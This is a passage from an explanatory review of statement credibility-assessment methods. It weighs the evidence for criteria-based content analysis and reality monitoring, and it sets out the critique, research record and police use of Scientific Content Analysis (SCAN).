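Researchers can avoid much of this uncertainty by choosing events that leave a record independent of anyone's account. Wolf and Steller chose childbirth because, like sexual abuse, it involves a person closely, takes away some of her control and causes distress, and because it is easy to establish whether a woman has had a child. Niehaus confirmed the traffic accidents in her study from hospital records and interviews with parents, and asked the other children's parents whether a story was untrue. These studies are quasi-experiments because the researchers compared people who had and had not experienced an event but could not randomly assign who experienced it.

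Niehaus reduced the resulting differences by matching the groups for age, sex and verbal ability. The 40 children who described their own accident scored on average 0.68 higher per criterion than the 40 who invented one. In 2013, Kirchler-Bölderl and colleagues repeated the comparison in Austria with a small sample of children aged only three to seven, 10 who had been in an accident and 29 who had not. The average difference was 0.32, with an uncertainty range that included zero, and the true accounts scored much lower than the invented ones on logical consistency.

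Studies of childbirth found larger differences, with an average effect size of 1.22 in Wolf and Steller's Berlin study and 1.93 in a Bremen study by Greuel and colleagues (1999), who compared 20 real with 20 invented accounts. The average was only 0.28 in the Scottish military exercise. Sporer and Masip suggest that the method works best for events that leave rich memories, such as giving birth, as opposed to losing a wallet. An effect size from a birth study therefore cannot be assumed to apply to a theft.

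The researchers in these studies know the facts for certain, but the studies lack much of what makes a real case difficult. The liars lied because a researcher asked them to, and nobody would go to prison if an interviewer believed them. They described a single event once, whereas a child in an abuse case may describe repeated acts to relatives, police and a court. Unlike the women who invented a birth, someone who falsely accuses a former partner of rape may have years of real experience with that person to draw on.

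Hans-Udo Bender (1987) studied real lies with serious consequences by using German perjury cases, in which a witness had testified in favour of a friend, relative or colleague at one trial and was later accused of lying. A confession or objective evidence, such as a log of car journeys, exposed more than half of the 42 false statements. The 53 statements he classed as true scored higher than the false ones on every criterion that resembles one in CBCA, with effect sizes from 0.23 to 1.65. But he classed other witnesses' statements as true because they contradicted the perjury, which does not show that everything else in them was correct. He also seems to have scored the main sample by himself, and may have known how the cases ended.

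A newer idea, from *Proposing immersive virtual reality scenarios for validating verbal content analysis methods* (2024), is to test the methods on adults who have gone through a scene in virtual reality. Researchers would know exactly what each person had seen and heard, and could stage scenes more upsetting than an ordinary laboratory task, though participants would still know that the scene was a simulation.

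### Which studies survive a review

Sporer and Masip searched more than 800 English and German sources, including unpublished theses, and found 36 field studies of CBCA. Two coders examined how each study had established the truth and looked for other serious faults. They excluded 22 studies, judged 12 sound and accepted two with reservations. They agreed closely (weighted kappa = 0.86), and neither called a study sound that the other called unusable. Some of the excluded studies used raters who knew which allegations were true, used CBCA criteria to establish the truth, or analysed police notes instead of the witness's own words.

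Bender's perjury study was one of the two accepted with reservations. In the other, Rüth-Bemelmanns (1984) had 50 children talk about owning a cat, although half of them did not own one. Rüth-Bemelmanns was the only rater and classified 49 of the 50 correctly, a result that Sporer and Masip consider unrealistic. The sound studies include Sporer's own unpublished data from the Scottish exercise, but these gave one of the smallest effects, so including them did not make the method look more effective.

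Strict selection does not catch every numerical error. Boychuk's thesis gives a test statistic for criterion 19, details characteristic of the offence, that implies an effect size of 1.94. Sporer and Masip recalculated it from the percentages in the thesis, got 0.41, and concluded that she had made a typing error. By then, Amado and colleagues (2015) had reported an average of 1.25 for this criterion in a meta-analysis of children's accounts, based on only five studies. If they weighted all five equally and used the wrong figure, correcting it would lower the average by about 0.3.

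Wolf and Steller's birth study led to a different error in the meta-analysis. A statistical rule that used 18 criteria classified all 30 women correctly, but a rule with that many adjustable weights can fit almost any division of 30 people, and nobody tested it on new accounts. Oberlader and colleagues converted this perfect result into an effect of 3.66, the largest in their meta-analysis, although the average effect across the criteria was about a third of that.

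With the two doubtful studies left out, Sporer and Masip obtained similar averages for abuse cases and for quasi-experiments.

| | Average g per criterion | g for the total score |
|---|---|---|
| Six studies of abuse allegations | 0.53 (0.27 to 0.79) | 1.08 (0.42 to 1.75) |
| Six quasi-experiments on other events | 0.57 (0.31 to 0.83) | 1.03 (0.21 to 1.85) |

The average effect size for the total score in abuse cases depends heavily on the study by Roma and colleagues. The other four studies in the earlier table average 0.73, which lowers the corresponding AUC from 0.78 to 0.70. That is still well above the typical cue to deception, but it makes Amado and colleagues' 2015 estimate of 2.40 for the total score in eight field studies look much too high.

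The criteria that did best in abuse cases also tended to do best in the quasi-experiments, with a correlation of 0.73 across the 19 criteria. This is the best evidence that the results from real cases are not just circular, because whether a woman had given birth did not depend on a judge's decision. The results from real cases may still be somewhat inflated, since judges may also trust the features that really are more common in true accounts. Eight criteria separated true from false accounts in both kinds of study. Raising doubts about one's own testimony and pardoning the perpetrator did not separate them in either kind.

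*A Meta-Analysis of Field Studies on Criteria-Based Content Analysis* (Sporer, Hauch and colleagues, 2025) again included only studies that met strict rules for ground truth. It found that individual criteria had much larger effects than most cues in earlier meta-analyses of deception, and that effects were similar for statements about abuse and about other events. Sporer and colleagues propose an unweighted mean across the criteria as an alternative to the traditional total.

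Sporer and colleagues also found that the effects varied with the base rate, the share of accounts in a sample that researchers counted as true. Among the five abuse studies, this share ranged from 55 per cent in Italy to 85 per cent in Israel. The relative size of the true and false groups should not by itself change the average difference between them. A likely reason for the variation is that samples with different base rates also differ in how researchers chose the cases, or in how many they put in the wrong group.

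## From a score to a verdict on one statement

An assessor has to reach a conclusion about one witness, and a difference between group averages is of limited help when the groups' scores overlap. Suppose a scoring method gives false accounts an average of 8 points, with a standard deviation of 3. True accounts average 9.5 points if the effect size is 0.5, or 10.4 if it is 0.8. If the scores follow normal curves, 100 accounts of each kind would fall roughly as follows. (Rounding makes the last column add up to 102.)

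| Score | False accounts | True accounts, d = 0.5 | True accounts, d = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 5 | 16 | 7 | 4 |
| 5 to 8 | 34 | 24 | 18 |
| 8 to 11 | 34 | 38 | 37 |
| 11 to 14 | 14 | 24 | 31 |
| Above 14 | 2 | 7 | 12 |

More than a third of all accounts score between 8 and 11, where true and false accounts are almost equally common even at an effect size of 0.8. A score above 14 is more informative, but few accounts score that high. In that range, true accounts outnumber false ones by about three to one at an effect size of 0.5 and five to one at 0.8.

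The cut-off that makes the fewest mistakes lies halfway between the two averages. With equal numbers of true and false accounts, it classifies a share Φ(d/2) correctly, where d is the effect size. That is 60 per cent at an effect size of 0.5 and 66 per cent at 0.8. A court that worries more about false accusations could require a higher score. To accept only 5 per cent of false accounts, it would have to set the cut-off at about 13, which would also reduce the share of true accounts it accepts to 13 per cent at 0.5 and 20 per cent at 0.8. Similarly, the German rule of starting from the assumption of untruth protects the accused by setting a higher standard for the statement, but the expert will leave more true statements unconfirmed.

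### The pooled estimates

In 2015, Amado, Arce and Fariña pooled 20 studies of children's accounts and found an effect size of 0.79 for the total score on criteria-based content analysis, enough to classify about 65 per cent of accounts correctly. They concluded that the method largely met American standards for scientific evidence but that nobody should use it as a checklist, partly because it has no objective decision rule. *Criteria-Based Content Analysis (CBCA) reality criteria in adults* (Amado, Arce and colleagues, 2016) found effect sizes below 0.50 for 17 of the 19 criteria. Those for self-deprecation and pardoning the perpetrator were close to zero.

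The 2016 meta-analysis by Oberlader and colleagues combined 56 studies of children and adults, covering both CBCA and reality monitoring (RM), and found an average effect size of 1.03. With an effect of that size, an assessor who set the cut-off so that both kinds of error were equally common would accept about 70 per cent of true accounts and 30 per cent of false ones. An earlier review by Vrij had also put the error rate in laboratory studies at about 30 per cent. To accept 99 per cent of true accounts, an assessor would have to accept 90 per cent of false ones too.

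In 2019, Oberlader and colleagues published a correction because they had entered the data from the Berlin childbirth study twice, once from a book chapter and once from an unpublished thesis. Removing the thesis lowered the average effect only to 0.98, but one of the original findings, that unpublished studies had larger effects than published ones (1.71 against 0.89), no longer held. Effects in the original analysis ranged from −0.25 to 3.67 across studies, and chance could explain only a small part of this variation.

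### Correcting for studies that nobody published

One way to look for publication bias is to compare small studies with large ones. The results of small studies should scatter evenly around the average unless weak results are missing, in which case fewer will fall on one side.

The trim-and-fill method estimates how many studies are missing from the thin side, adds that many imaginary ones, each mirroring a strong result on the other side, and recalculates the average. Oberlader and colleagues estimated the number of missing studies in two ways, which gave zero and 14. Adding 14 studies reduced the effect from 1.03 to 0.58, with an uncertainty range from 0.26 to 0.91. At 0.58, the best cut-off classifies 61 per cent of accounts correctly. Oberlader and colleagues regarded 0.58 as a lower limit, because their analysis already included unpublished studies.

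Oberlader, Quinten and colleagues (2021) examined the problem again in *Validity of content-based techniques for credibility assessment*, using 71 studies. Simulations had meanwhile shown that pooling a biased set of studies can produce false-positive rates of up to 100 per cent, so a worthless method could appear to work every time. The researchers therefore tested several methods of correcting for bias and relied on the only one that performed well under conditions they had set in advance. After the correction, CBCA and RM still distinguished experience-based statements from fabricated ones, but the studies varied so much that the researchers could only place the effect in a range from moderate to large. By convention, a moderate effect is about 0.5 and a large one is 0.8 or more. The two columns for true accounts in the table of scores are therefore a reasonable guide to what an assessor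 can expect, though the actual effect may be somewhat larger.

These corrections adjust for missing results but cannot fix errors in the results that are included. If a study put true allegations in the false group, or overstated its own accuracy, that error stays in the average.

### A rule that fits its sample too well

Some studies overstate their accuracy because they build a rule and test it on the same accounts. They usually use discriminant analysis, which weights the criteria to best separate the true accounts in the sample from the false ones. The 2016 meta-analysis included 22 studies that used this method, and only three corrected for the problem. Those three had an average effect of 1.19, compared with 1.78 for the other 19, but with so few corrected studies the difference could be due to chance.

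The extreme case is the Berlin childbirth study, in which 18 criteria sorted 30 women perfectly. Suppose the researchers had given each woman 18 random numbers and tossed a coin to decide whether to call her a mother. In about 93 per cent of such experiments, some set of weights would separate the "mothers" from the others perfectly. (For n people and p random measurements, the chance of perfect separation equals the chance of getting at most p heads in n − 1 tosses of a fair coin, here at most 18 heads in 29 tosses.) Discriminant analysis does not always find the perfect weights, but it usually comes close. A perfect result from 18 criteria and 30 people is therefore hardly evidence that the criteria work.

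Cross-validation gives a fairer test. In the leave-one-out version, researchers set one account aside, calculate the weights from all the others, and use those weights to classify the account they set aside. They repeat this for every account, so no account helps to build the rule used to classify it. In the Scottish military exercise, which had 72 accounts, a rule with 17 criteria classified 82 per cent correctly at first and 72 per cent after cross-validation. In Niehaus's study of traffic accidents, which had 160 accounts, accuracy fell from 90 to 82 per cent. Cross-validation would probably have lowered accuracy more in the childbirth study, because it had so few women for each criterion.

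Two raters who read the childbirth accounts without knowing which women were mothers classified 80 and 93 per cent of them correctly, so the mothers' accounts did differ from the others. The raters' results are better evidence of this difference than the perfect score, because the raters could not adjust their judgements to fit the answers.

### What assessors decided

Several studies asked raters for a verdict as well as a score. In the Geneva study, the accounts in the "false" column are allegations that nobody could confirm, so some may have been true.

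| Study | Rater | True accounts accepted | False accounts rejected | All verdicts correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva, sexual abuse | First | 90% | 50% | 77% |
| | Second | 85% | 40% | 70% |
| | Third | 80% | 55% | 72% |
| England, sexual abuse | First | 95% | 60% | 84% |
| | Second | 81% | 80% | 81% |
| Berlin, childbirth | First | 100% | 60% | 80% |
| | Second | 93% | 93% | 93% |
| Germany, traffic accidents | Trained raters | 68% | 78% | 73% |
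| Scotland, military exercise | Guided by CBCA | 92% | 28% | 60% |

The last column depends on how many accounts in the sample were true. In Geneva, 40 of the 60 allegations were confirmed, so someone who believed every child would have been right 67 per cent of the time. The second rater did only three percentage points better than that. If half of the allegations had been true, the three raters would have been right in 70, 63 and 68 per cent of cases.

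In most rows, raters showed a truth bias, accepting true accounts more reliably than they rejected false ones. The trained raters in the traffic accident study did the reverse, while two untrained raters rejected only half of the invented accounts. The trained raters had practised intensively and also coded signs of lying, which may have made them more willing to disbelieve a child.

The English study by Akehurst and colleagues also tested the score alone. The best cut-off on either rater's total classified 68 per cent of the 31 accounts correctly, the same as believing every child, although it identified seven of the ten fabricated accounts. The raters' own verdicts were correct for 84 and 81 per cent of the accounts. The raters had the transcripts and knew the children's ages but not the facts of the cases, so they must have noticed something in the accounts that the total leaves out. Perhaps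 they gave more weight to a few telling details. However, the advantage is only four or five accounts, and the two raters disagreed about seven.

In Scotland, by contrast, a formula combining the guided rater's scores for the criteria classified 72 per cent of the accounts correctly after cross-validation, compared with 60 per cent for her own verdicts. Her ratings contained useful information, but she accepted far too many accounts as true. The formula had an advantage that no assessor has in a real case, because researchers fitted it using the other 71 accounts, already knowing which were true.

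### One verdict as evidence

A likelihood ratio measures how much a verdict should change someone's opinion. It is the share of true accounts that receive the verdict divided by the share of false accounts that receive it. The first Geneva rater called 90 per cent of the confirmed accounts credible and 50 per cent of the unconfirmed ones. If the unconfirmed accounts were all false, the likelihood ratio for "credible" is 0.90/0.50, or 1.8.

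The odds that an account is true after a verdict are the odds before it multiplied by the verdict's ratio. In the Geneva sample, 67 per cent of the accounts were confirmed, so the odds before the verdict were 2 to 1. A verdict of "credible" has a ratio of 1.8, which raises the odds to 3.6 to 1, a probability of about 78 per cent. The rater called 10 per cent of the confirmed accounts and 50 per cent of the unconfirmed ones "not credible," so that verdict has a ratio of 0.2 and lowers the odds to 0.4 to 1, a probability of about 29 per cent.

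The same verdict leads to different conclusions when the other evidence is stronger or weaker.

| Chance that the account is true before the verdict | After "credible" | After "not credible" |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 44% | 8% |
| 50% | 64% | 17% |
| 67% | 78% | 29% |
| 90% | 94% | 64% |

An allegation that the other evidence makes 90 per cent likely is still more likely true than false after this rater calls it not credible, and one that the other evidence makes 30 per cent likely is still more likely false after the rater calls it credible. An assessor cannot take this starting probability from the Geneva sample, because researchers chose its 60 cases and the mix of true and false allegations among them may be very different from the mix that reaches a particular court.

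The ratios are also very uncertain. The rater accepted 10 of only 20 unconfirmed accounts, so the long-run rate of accepting such accounts could be anywhere from about 30 to 70 per cent. The ratio of 1.8 has a 95 per cent uncertainty range of 1.1 to 2.8, so a "credible" verdict could raise the chance of truth from 67 per cent to between 70 and 85 per cent. The ratio for "not credible" could be between 0.07 and 0.56, which would lower the chance of truth to between 13 and 53 per cent.

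The result also depends on who gives the verdict. A verdict of "not credible" from either of the other Geneva raters would have lowered the 67 per cent only to about 42 or 43 per cent. The second English rater did better, with a ratio of about 4 for accepting an account, but only ten accounts in that study were fabricated, and the ratio's uncertainty range is about 1.2 to 14.

If some of Geneva's unconfirmed allegations were true, the rater did better than these figures suggest. If five of the 20 were true and the rater accepted them as often as the confirmed ones, the share of false accounts accepted would fall to about 37 per cent, and the ratio for "credible" would rise to about 2.5.

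Bender, who studied perjury cases, applied the same kind of ratio to single criteria in 1987. The ratio can show that a rare criterion is useful even if it has little effect on group averages. If 4 per cent of true accounts and 0.5 per cent of false ones contained a misunderstood detail, finding such a detail would multiply the odds that the account is true by eight, though an assessor would seldom find one. Bender also considered how criteria depend on one another. An assessor who multiplies the ratios for quoted speech and for descriptions of interactions may count a single remembered conversation twice.

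### What the rest of the procedure adds

Defenders of statement validity assessment (SVA) would object that none of these raters carried out the full procedure, in which an expert weighs the score along with the rest of the case. *Proposing immersive virtual reality scenarios for validating verbal content analysis methods* compares this weighing to structured professional judgement, which is used to assess whether offenders will reoffend. Experts using that method decide for themselves how much each factor matters.

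The objection is reasonable. Raters can't tell from a transcript alone that a witness has coached herself, so an expert who finds this out could avoid a mistake that the Geneva raters could not. But the extra information improves accuracy only if experts use it well, and Oberlader and colleagues point out that experts have no norms for doing so. Nobody has established how rich an account to expect from a person with a given level of ability. Two experts could agree on which criteria a statement meets and on the witness's intelligence, and still disagree about whether she could have invented it.

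None of the studies described here measured the accuracy of the full procedure. The field studies tested scores and verdicts based mainly on transcripts. The Munich reports came from full assessments but cannot show how accurate those assessments were. SVA may therefore be considerably more accurate than CBCA alone, but experts may also use the additional information to explain away scores that conflict with their first impression. Researchers could test this by giving experts case files that are complete except for the decisive evidence, such as a DNA result, and then comparing the experts' conclusions with that evidence.

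Using the rest of the case can also lead the court to count the same fact twice. In the Harbour Road case, this would happen if the expert became more doubtful because the cyclist wants compensation, and the judge then treated the compensation claim as a further reason for doubt. The judge can avoid this only if the expert reports separately what she concluded from the account itself and what she took from the rest of the file.

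## Scientific Content Analysis (SCAN) and its use by police without validation

Researchers have measured the error rates of criteria-based content analysis (CBCA) and reality monitoring (RM), but many police officers judge statements with Scientific Content Analysis (SCAN), which has much less research behind it. In 2006 the psychologist Aldert Vrij asked about 100 criminal investigators from several countries which lie-detection tool they used most, and SCAN was the most common answer. Armstrong and Sheckler report this in their 2019 ProPublica investigation, *Why Are Cops Around the World Using This Outlandish Mindreading Tool*.

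Avinoam Sapir, a former polygraph examiner with the Israeli police, developed SCAN from his experience examining people. He moved to the United States in the mid-1980s and teaches the method through his company, the Laboratory for Scientific Interrogation (LSI), in Phoenix. The basic course takes three days, or 26 hours, according to *LSI Basic Course on SCAN* (2008), an entry in the US Federal Aviation Administration's training catalogue.

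### Marking up a statement

The investigator asks a suspect, witness or alleged victim to write down everything that happened in a certain period, often a whole day, and does not interrupt or help. The analyst then circles every pronoun on a copy of the handwritten pages and marks other features in colour, such as unimportant information in yellow and missing time or information in pink. Sapir prefers the analyst to know nothing about the case, because outside knowledge might contaminate the analysis. By contrast, an expert who carries out statement validity assessment (SVA) begins with the case file. Working without the file protects a SCAN analyst from other people's suspicions, but it also prevents her from learning that the writer has dyslexia or is using a second language.

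Suppose £900 disappears from an office safe, and an employee writes:

> Got up at seven, brushed my teeth and drove my car to work. My manager, Dana Reid, opened the safe at nine, and I counted £900 into it. Later on I had lunch with Priya. I think we left at one. No, half past. I was nervous all afternoon. At four, Dana found the safe empty. I sat with her until the police came, then walked to the vehicle and drove home. I would never steal from my employer.

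The table applies the 12 criteria researchers have usually tested. Most of the reasons come from *Detecting Deception by Analyzing Written Statements in Korean* (Kang and Lee, 2014).

| Criterion | In the statement | Counts towards | Reason offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denial of allegations | "I would never steal," not "I did not take the money" | Deception | Truthful people deny an accusation directly |
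| Social introductions | Dana has a name and a role, Priya only a name | Truth for Dana, deception for Priya | Liars are vague about the people involved |
| Structure | The discovery takes up one sentence in nine | Deception | Liars shorten the main event to hide part of it |
| Emotions | "I was nervous" comes before the discovery | Deception | Fear should follow its cause |
| Objective and subjective time | Nothing about the hours between nine and half past one | Deception | Writers pass quickly over time they want to hide |
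| First person singular, past tense | "I counted" | Truth | Sapir considers this the typical form of a truthful statement |
| Pronouns | "Got up" has no "I" | Deception | Liars avoid committing themselves to what they write |
| Change in language | "My car" becomes "the vehicle" | Deception, unless events justify the change | Something has changed in the writer's mind |
| Spontaneous corrections | "No, half past" | Deception | The writer is under strain from hiding something |
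| Lack of conviction or memory | "I think" | Deception | A hedge weakens the claim in advance |
| Out of sequence or extraneous information | "Brushed my teeth" | Deception | Irrelevant details fill the gap left by what the writer removed |
| Missing information | "Later on" | Deception | The phrase skips over something |

An honest employee could have written every line of this statement. She might have been nervous about a medical appointment, and few people would describe their whole morning at work when asked about a theft that afternoon.

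Some of the expected proportions are also hard to meet together. Sapir expects 20 per cent of a truthful statement to lead up to the event, 50 per cent to describe it and 30 per cent to cover what followed. Kang and Lee also cite another practitioner's rule that fewer than three lines for each hour suggests deception. The employee got up at seven in the morning and Dana found the safe empty at four, so those nine hours would need at least 27 lines. If those lines made up 20 per cent of the statement, it would be at least 135 lines long, with about 67 of them on the discovery of the empty safe.

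Vrij (2015), in *Deception Detection*, found no underlying theory in the SCAN literature. Because at least four of the criteria concern what the writer left out, he infers that the method assumes liars choose words that fit what they know but hide their guilt. This assumption is plausible, but it does not explain why a truthful account should divide into 20, 50 and 30 per cent.

### Cues that count the opposite way in CBCA

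The employee's correction, her hedge and her remark about brushing her teeth would count in her favour under CBCA. In the Harbour Road case, the correction about the hooting, the forgotten colour of the van and the woman with the oranges contributed to the cyclist's long account scoring 14. A SCAN analyst would mark all three as signs of deception.

A liar may avoid correcting herself because she fears it looks like poor memory, as CBCA assumes, or she may correct herself because she has just decided to hide something, as SCAN assumes. Both explanations are plausible, so only data can show which happens more often. Vrij concludes that research supports only the CBCA interpretation of the criteria the two methods share. The High-Value Detainee Interrogation Group (2016), a US government body that reviewed the science of interrogation, also counts corrections and memory gaps as signs of truth.

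The support may not extend to written statements. In the largest of the experiments described below, corrections appeared in 56 per cent of true statements and 58 per cent of fabricated ones, and expressions of uncertainty or forgetting appeared in 19 and 16 per cent respectively, so neither interpretation would have helped to tell them apart. People writing alone have time to plan each sentence, so their corrections may be less informative than those of people answering aloud.

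### Two studies of real suspects' statements

SCAN users cite a 1994 study by Lawrence Driscoll, who classed 30 statements by suspects as apparently accurate or doubtful. SCAN gave the same classification for about 83 per cent of them. But Driscoll could not establish which statements were true, so his own classifications may have been wrong, and the figure does not establish SCAN's accuracy.

*Reading Between the Lines* (Smith, 2001) tested SCAN for possible use by British police. Five groups of assessors judged 27 statements that police had classified as truthful, false or undecided from confessions and other evidence. Three groups had SCAN training and varying experience of using it. The other two, newly recruited officers and experienced officers, judged without it. The SCAN groups were right 78 per cent of the time, and the experienced officers did about as well. Smith found no clear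 evidence that SCAN improved an experienced investigator's judgement.

The ground truth here was also uncertain. Bogaard, Meijer and colleagues (2016), in *Scientific Content Analysis (SCAN) Cannot Distinguish Between Truthful and Fabricated Accounts*, point out that a SCAN result may have influenced the investigation that later supplied the evidence, a circularity that also weakens some field studies of CBCA. This makes the 78 per cent hard to interpret. The comparison between the groups is more informative, because any influence of SCAN on the classification should have favoured the SCAN users, and they still did no better than experienced colleagues. Armistead (2011) disputed that Smith's data supported this conclusion.

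### Experiments with known truth

In a 1996 mock-crime experiment, Porter and Yuille tested three SCAN criteria (structure, pronouns and unnecessary connecting words) and found no significant differences between true and false statements. Nahari, Vrij and Fisher (2012), in *Does the truth come out in the writing*, tested a fuller list on 61 students. Some stole an exam paper in a mock theft and then lied, either about everything they had done or only about the theft. Others were innocent and told the truth. SCAN scores did not distinguish the groups, but RM scores for the same statements classified 71 per cent of truth tellers and liars correctly, so the statements contained differences that SCAN did not detect.

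Bogaard, Meijer and Vrij (2014), in *Using an Example Statement Increases Information but Does Not Increase Accuracy*, also found that total scores on CBCA and RM separated true from fabricated statements about negative events, but 12 SCAN criteria did not. Bogaard and colleagues' 2016 experiment included 32 people from that study and 85 new ones, all students in Maastricht. Each wrote one true and one invented statement about a recent bad experience, giving 234 statements. A rater who had taken the SCAN course scored all of them, and three other raters split the statements between them for a second scoring. Nobody had accused the students of anything, so the criterion on denials did not apply.

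| Criterion | SCAN expects it more often in | True statements | Fabricated statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social introductions | True | 77% | 87% |
| Structure | True | 68% | 56% |
| Emotions | True | 84% | 76% |
| Objective and subjective time | True | 62% | 69% |
| First person singular, past tense | True | 92% | 94% |
| Pronouns | True | 97% | 97% |
| Change in language | Fabricated | 12% | 25% |
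| Spontaneous corrections | Fabricated | 56% | 58% |
| Lack of conviction or memory | Fabricated | 19% | 16% |
| Out of sequence or extraneous information | Fabricated | 21% | 22% |
| Missing information | Fabricated | 75% | 68% |

Five criteria differed between true and fabricated statements in the direction SCAN predicts, five differed in the opposite direction, and one did not differ. The average total score was 5.33 for true statements and 5.15 for fabricated ones, with a standard deviation of just over 2 in each group. A rule that weighted the criteria to fit the sample classified 62 per cent of the statements correctly, but only 51 per cent after cross-validation.

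Only change in language showed some promise. Finding it would roughly double the odds that a statement was fabricated, though three-quarters of the fabricated statements did not contain it. Bogaard and colleagues were testing ten criteria, so they counted a difference as significant only if chance would produce one that large less than once in 100 studies. They report that change in language met this threshold, but their published estimate and standard error imply a probability of about 1.3 in 100, which is above it. They also scored every change in language, because Sapir's manual does not explain when events justify a change.

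Kang and Lee obtained a much better result, classifying 81.6 per cent of statements correctly. Thirty Korean students described a word game they had just played, which two visitors had interrupted. Another 30 had only heard about the game but described it as if they had taken part. Raters scored each statement from 1 to 9 on 13 criteria, and statements averaging above 5 were classified as true.

The Korean raters may have been responding to something other than the criteria. Kang and Lee suspect that length and neat handwriting impressed them, and the true statements were longer, averaging 24 lines against 18 for the false ones. In Maastricht, length could not help raters tell true statements from fabricated ones, because the two were almost equally long, at 265 and 262 words. The Korean raters' scores were also less consistent than researchers generally want (Cronbach's alpha was 0.58, below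 the usual minimum of 0.70).

In *SCAN as an investigative tool*, Vanderhallen, Jaspaert and Vervaeke (2016) asked police officers trained in SCAN to reach their own verdicts on four statements about traffic accidents. They were right 68 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for officers who did not use SCAN and 65 per cent for students. The training gave no visible advantage, though four statements are too few to estimate anyone's accuracy precisely.

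### Why SCAN verdicts go wrong

SCAN can produce wrong verdicts because it uses cues that carry no information about truthfulness, because analysts notice different things in a statement, and because they draw different conclusions even when they mark the same passages. Solving one of these problems does not solve the others.

Vanderhallen and colleagues found little agreement about which criteria a statement contained, and Smith found that different experts justified their decisions with different criteria. Better instructions can largely fix this disagreement. Raters in Maastricht, using a three-point scale after two hours of training, reached an average kappa of 0.77 for true statements and 0.78 for fabricated ones. Their scores still did not distinguish true statements from fabricated ones. Disagreement between raters cannot explain that result, so the criteria themselves were uninformative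 for those statements.

SCAN also has no fixed rule for reaching a verdict. In *SCAN is largely driven by 12 criteria*, Bogaard, Meijer and colleagues (2014) studied 82 sexual abuse cases in which Dutch police had applied SCAN, and noted that it lacks a well-defined list of criteria and a standard way of scoring them. Analysts report what they noticed and then give a conclusion, without saying how much each criterion counted. Descriptions of the same criterion can also conflict. Kang and Lee treat fear mentioned before its cause as a sign of deception, while the High-Value Detainee Interrogation Group lists emotions before, during and after the climax as a supposed sign of truth.

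Sapir sometimes gives numbers. In an analysis of a memoir by the former FBI director James Comey, he counted 20 uses of "left" and one of "departed," and judged the scene with "departed" quite likely to be deceptive. He states in a footnote that a ratio of 3 to 1 means likely deception and 4 to 1 definite deception, but he gives no source. Almost any book contains a common word and a rarer synonym in those ratios. Sapir also took Comey's references to opening and closing doors as signs of possible sexual abuse in childhood.

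### Police use in the United States and elsewhere

In 2019 LSI's website listed 417 American agencies with SCAN training, and ProPublica obtained purchase records from 40 state and local agencies. The US State Department spent $132,500 on LSI training in 2014, and the Defense Department spent $97,000 in 2015. Police in Australia, Belgium, Canada, the Netherlands, the United Kingdom and several other countries have also received training.

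In 2016, the High-Value Detainee Interrogation Group, run jointly by the FBI, the CIA and the Defense Department, reported that SCAN was widely used despite a lack of supporting research. It named the FBI, the CIA and US Army military intelligence among the users. *The Scientific Basis, Reliability and Validity* (Areh, 2016), a review on a Slovenian police website, classed SCAN as pseudoscientific. In 2018, the FBI paid LSI at least $1,800 for training.

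ProPublica describes how one detective used SCAN after Sandra Hernandez disappeared in Elkhart, Indiana, in 1992. Police gave a nine-page questionnaire to her colleague Ricky Joyner, who described his day in clipped, misspelled notes such as "Went ot work." The detective called the omission of "I" a signal of deception. He also objected that Joyner had written "a" girlfriend instead of "my" and that Joyner's handwriting grew larger in the last two lines. Joyner had written only "No" when asked whether he had caused Hernandez to go missing. In his report, the detective called Joyner deceptive and a second suspect truthful.

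A court later convicted Joyner of murdering Hernandez, partly on forensic evidence that ProPublica and the *South Bend Tribune* have questioned. The conviction does not show that the detective's reasoning was sound. When Joyner's lawyer asked whether a person's command of English could affect the result, the detective said under oath that he had struggled with the same questions during his training.

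SCAN rarely reaches a courtroom, so judges and defence lawyers seldom examine it. At a 1997 trial in North Carolina, a social worker testified that a foster mother's mention of brushing her teeth signalled deception and that her writing "the baby" indicated abuse. The court acquitted the foster mother.

ProPublica's figures are seven years old. The FAA's catalogue still lists the SCAN course as active, although that does not show that anyone attends it. Training in similar methods continues. The Nebraska Law Enforcement Training Center's *Statement Analysis Training* flyer advertised a one-day course by another provider for September 2026.

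### Does it only guide the questioning?

LSI told ProPublica that SCAN is meant to clear the innocent, not to accuse, and that physical evidence or a freely given confession solves each case. The Texas Rangers, who sent 26 people for training in 2017 and 17 in 2019, called it one tool among many and said they must corroborate every statement independently. Smith also thought it could be useful early in an investigation. If these users are right, a mistaken analysis does little harm, because someone will check it.

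LSI promised more than this in its marketing. Its website said an investigator could fax questionnaires to a hundred people, review the replies in less than an hour and "solve the case." The Skeptic's Dictionary's *L.S.I. SCAN* quotes the company's claim that an analysis reveals whether the writer was involved in the crime. Such an analysis can clear people as well as implicate them. If SCAN works no better than chance, it will clear guilty people about as often as innocent ones, and police may then stop investigating the guilty people it cleared.

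SCAN is easier to defend as a way to find questions to ask. "Later on" in the employee's statement is a good reason to ask what she did between nine and half past one. But an officer can ask that without believing the phrase suggests lying, and that belief can do harm. Vrij warns that police who think a suspect is lying may use interrogation techniques meant to break down resistance, which can produce false confessions. LSI would then count the confession as support for the analysis.

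The experiments measured verdicts, so they do not show whether SCAN leads to better questions. LSI says that its students obtain much more information from people. But the students also learn to ask for a free, uninterrupted account, as CBCA interviewers do, and this could explain the reported improvement without the colouring and circling.

Bogaard says police who believe in SCAN dismiss the experiments, arguing that inventing a story in a laboratory is unlike lying about a real crime. The objection has some force, since the participants in Maastricht had nothing to lose. But SCAN's criteria are supposed to apply to lies in general, and Sapir applies them to memoirs and television interviews. Users could also object that researchers invented the total scores, but trained officers who reached verdicts in their own way still did no better than colleagues without SCAN.

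LSI says that investigators test SCAN every day by confirming its findings. These confirmations are selective, because a guilty person whom an analyst clears may never come to police attention again. The company also cites a survey by an unnamed US government agency that put SCAN's validity above 95 per cent. When Bogaard asked Sapir for data at a workshop in Ghent in 2010, he told her that he had some but would not publish it.

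### Questions to ask about any statement analysis tool

| Question | Answer for SCAN |
|---|---|
| Is there a theory that explains why the cues should differ between true and false statements? | No. Users offer a separate reason for each cue |
| Does the manual fix the list of cues and the way to score them? | No. Researchers had to choose 12 or 13 criteria and supply their own scales |
| Do trained users who work separately mark the same features? | Not reliably in practice, though they can with a researcher's scale |
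| Have independent researchers tested it on statements known to be true or false? | Yes. Most tests found no useful difference, and length may explain the Korean exception |
| Are its users more accurate than similar people without it? | Not in either study that compared them |
| Could an innocent writing habit produce the same marks? | Yes. In the Korean study, 46 of 60 statements began without "I," half of them true and half false |
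| Would a user find out about a wrong verdict? | Often not, especially if the mistake was to believe a liar |

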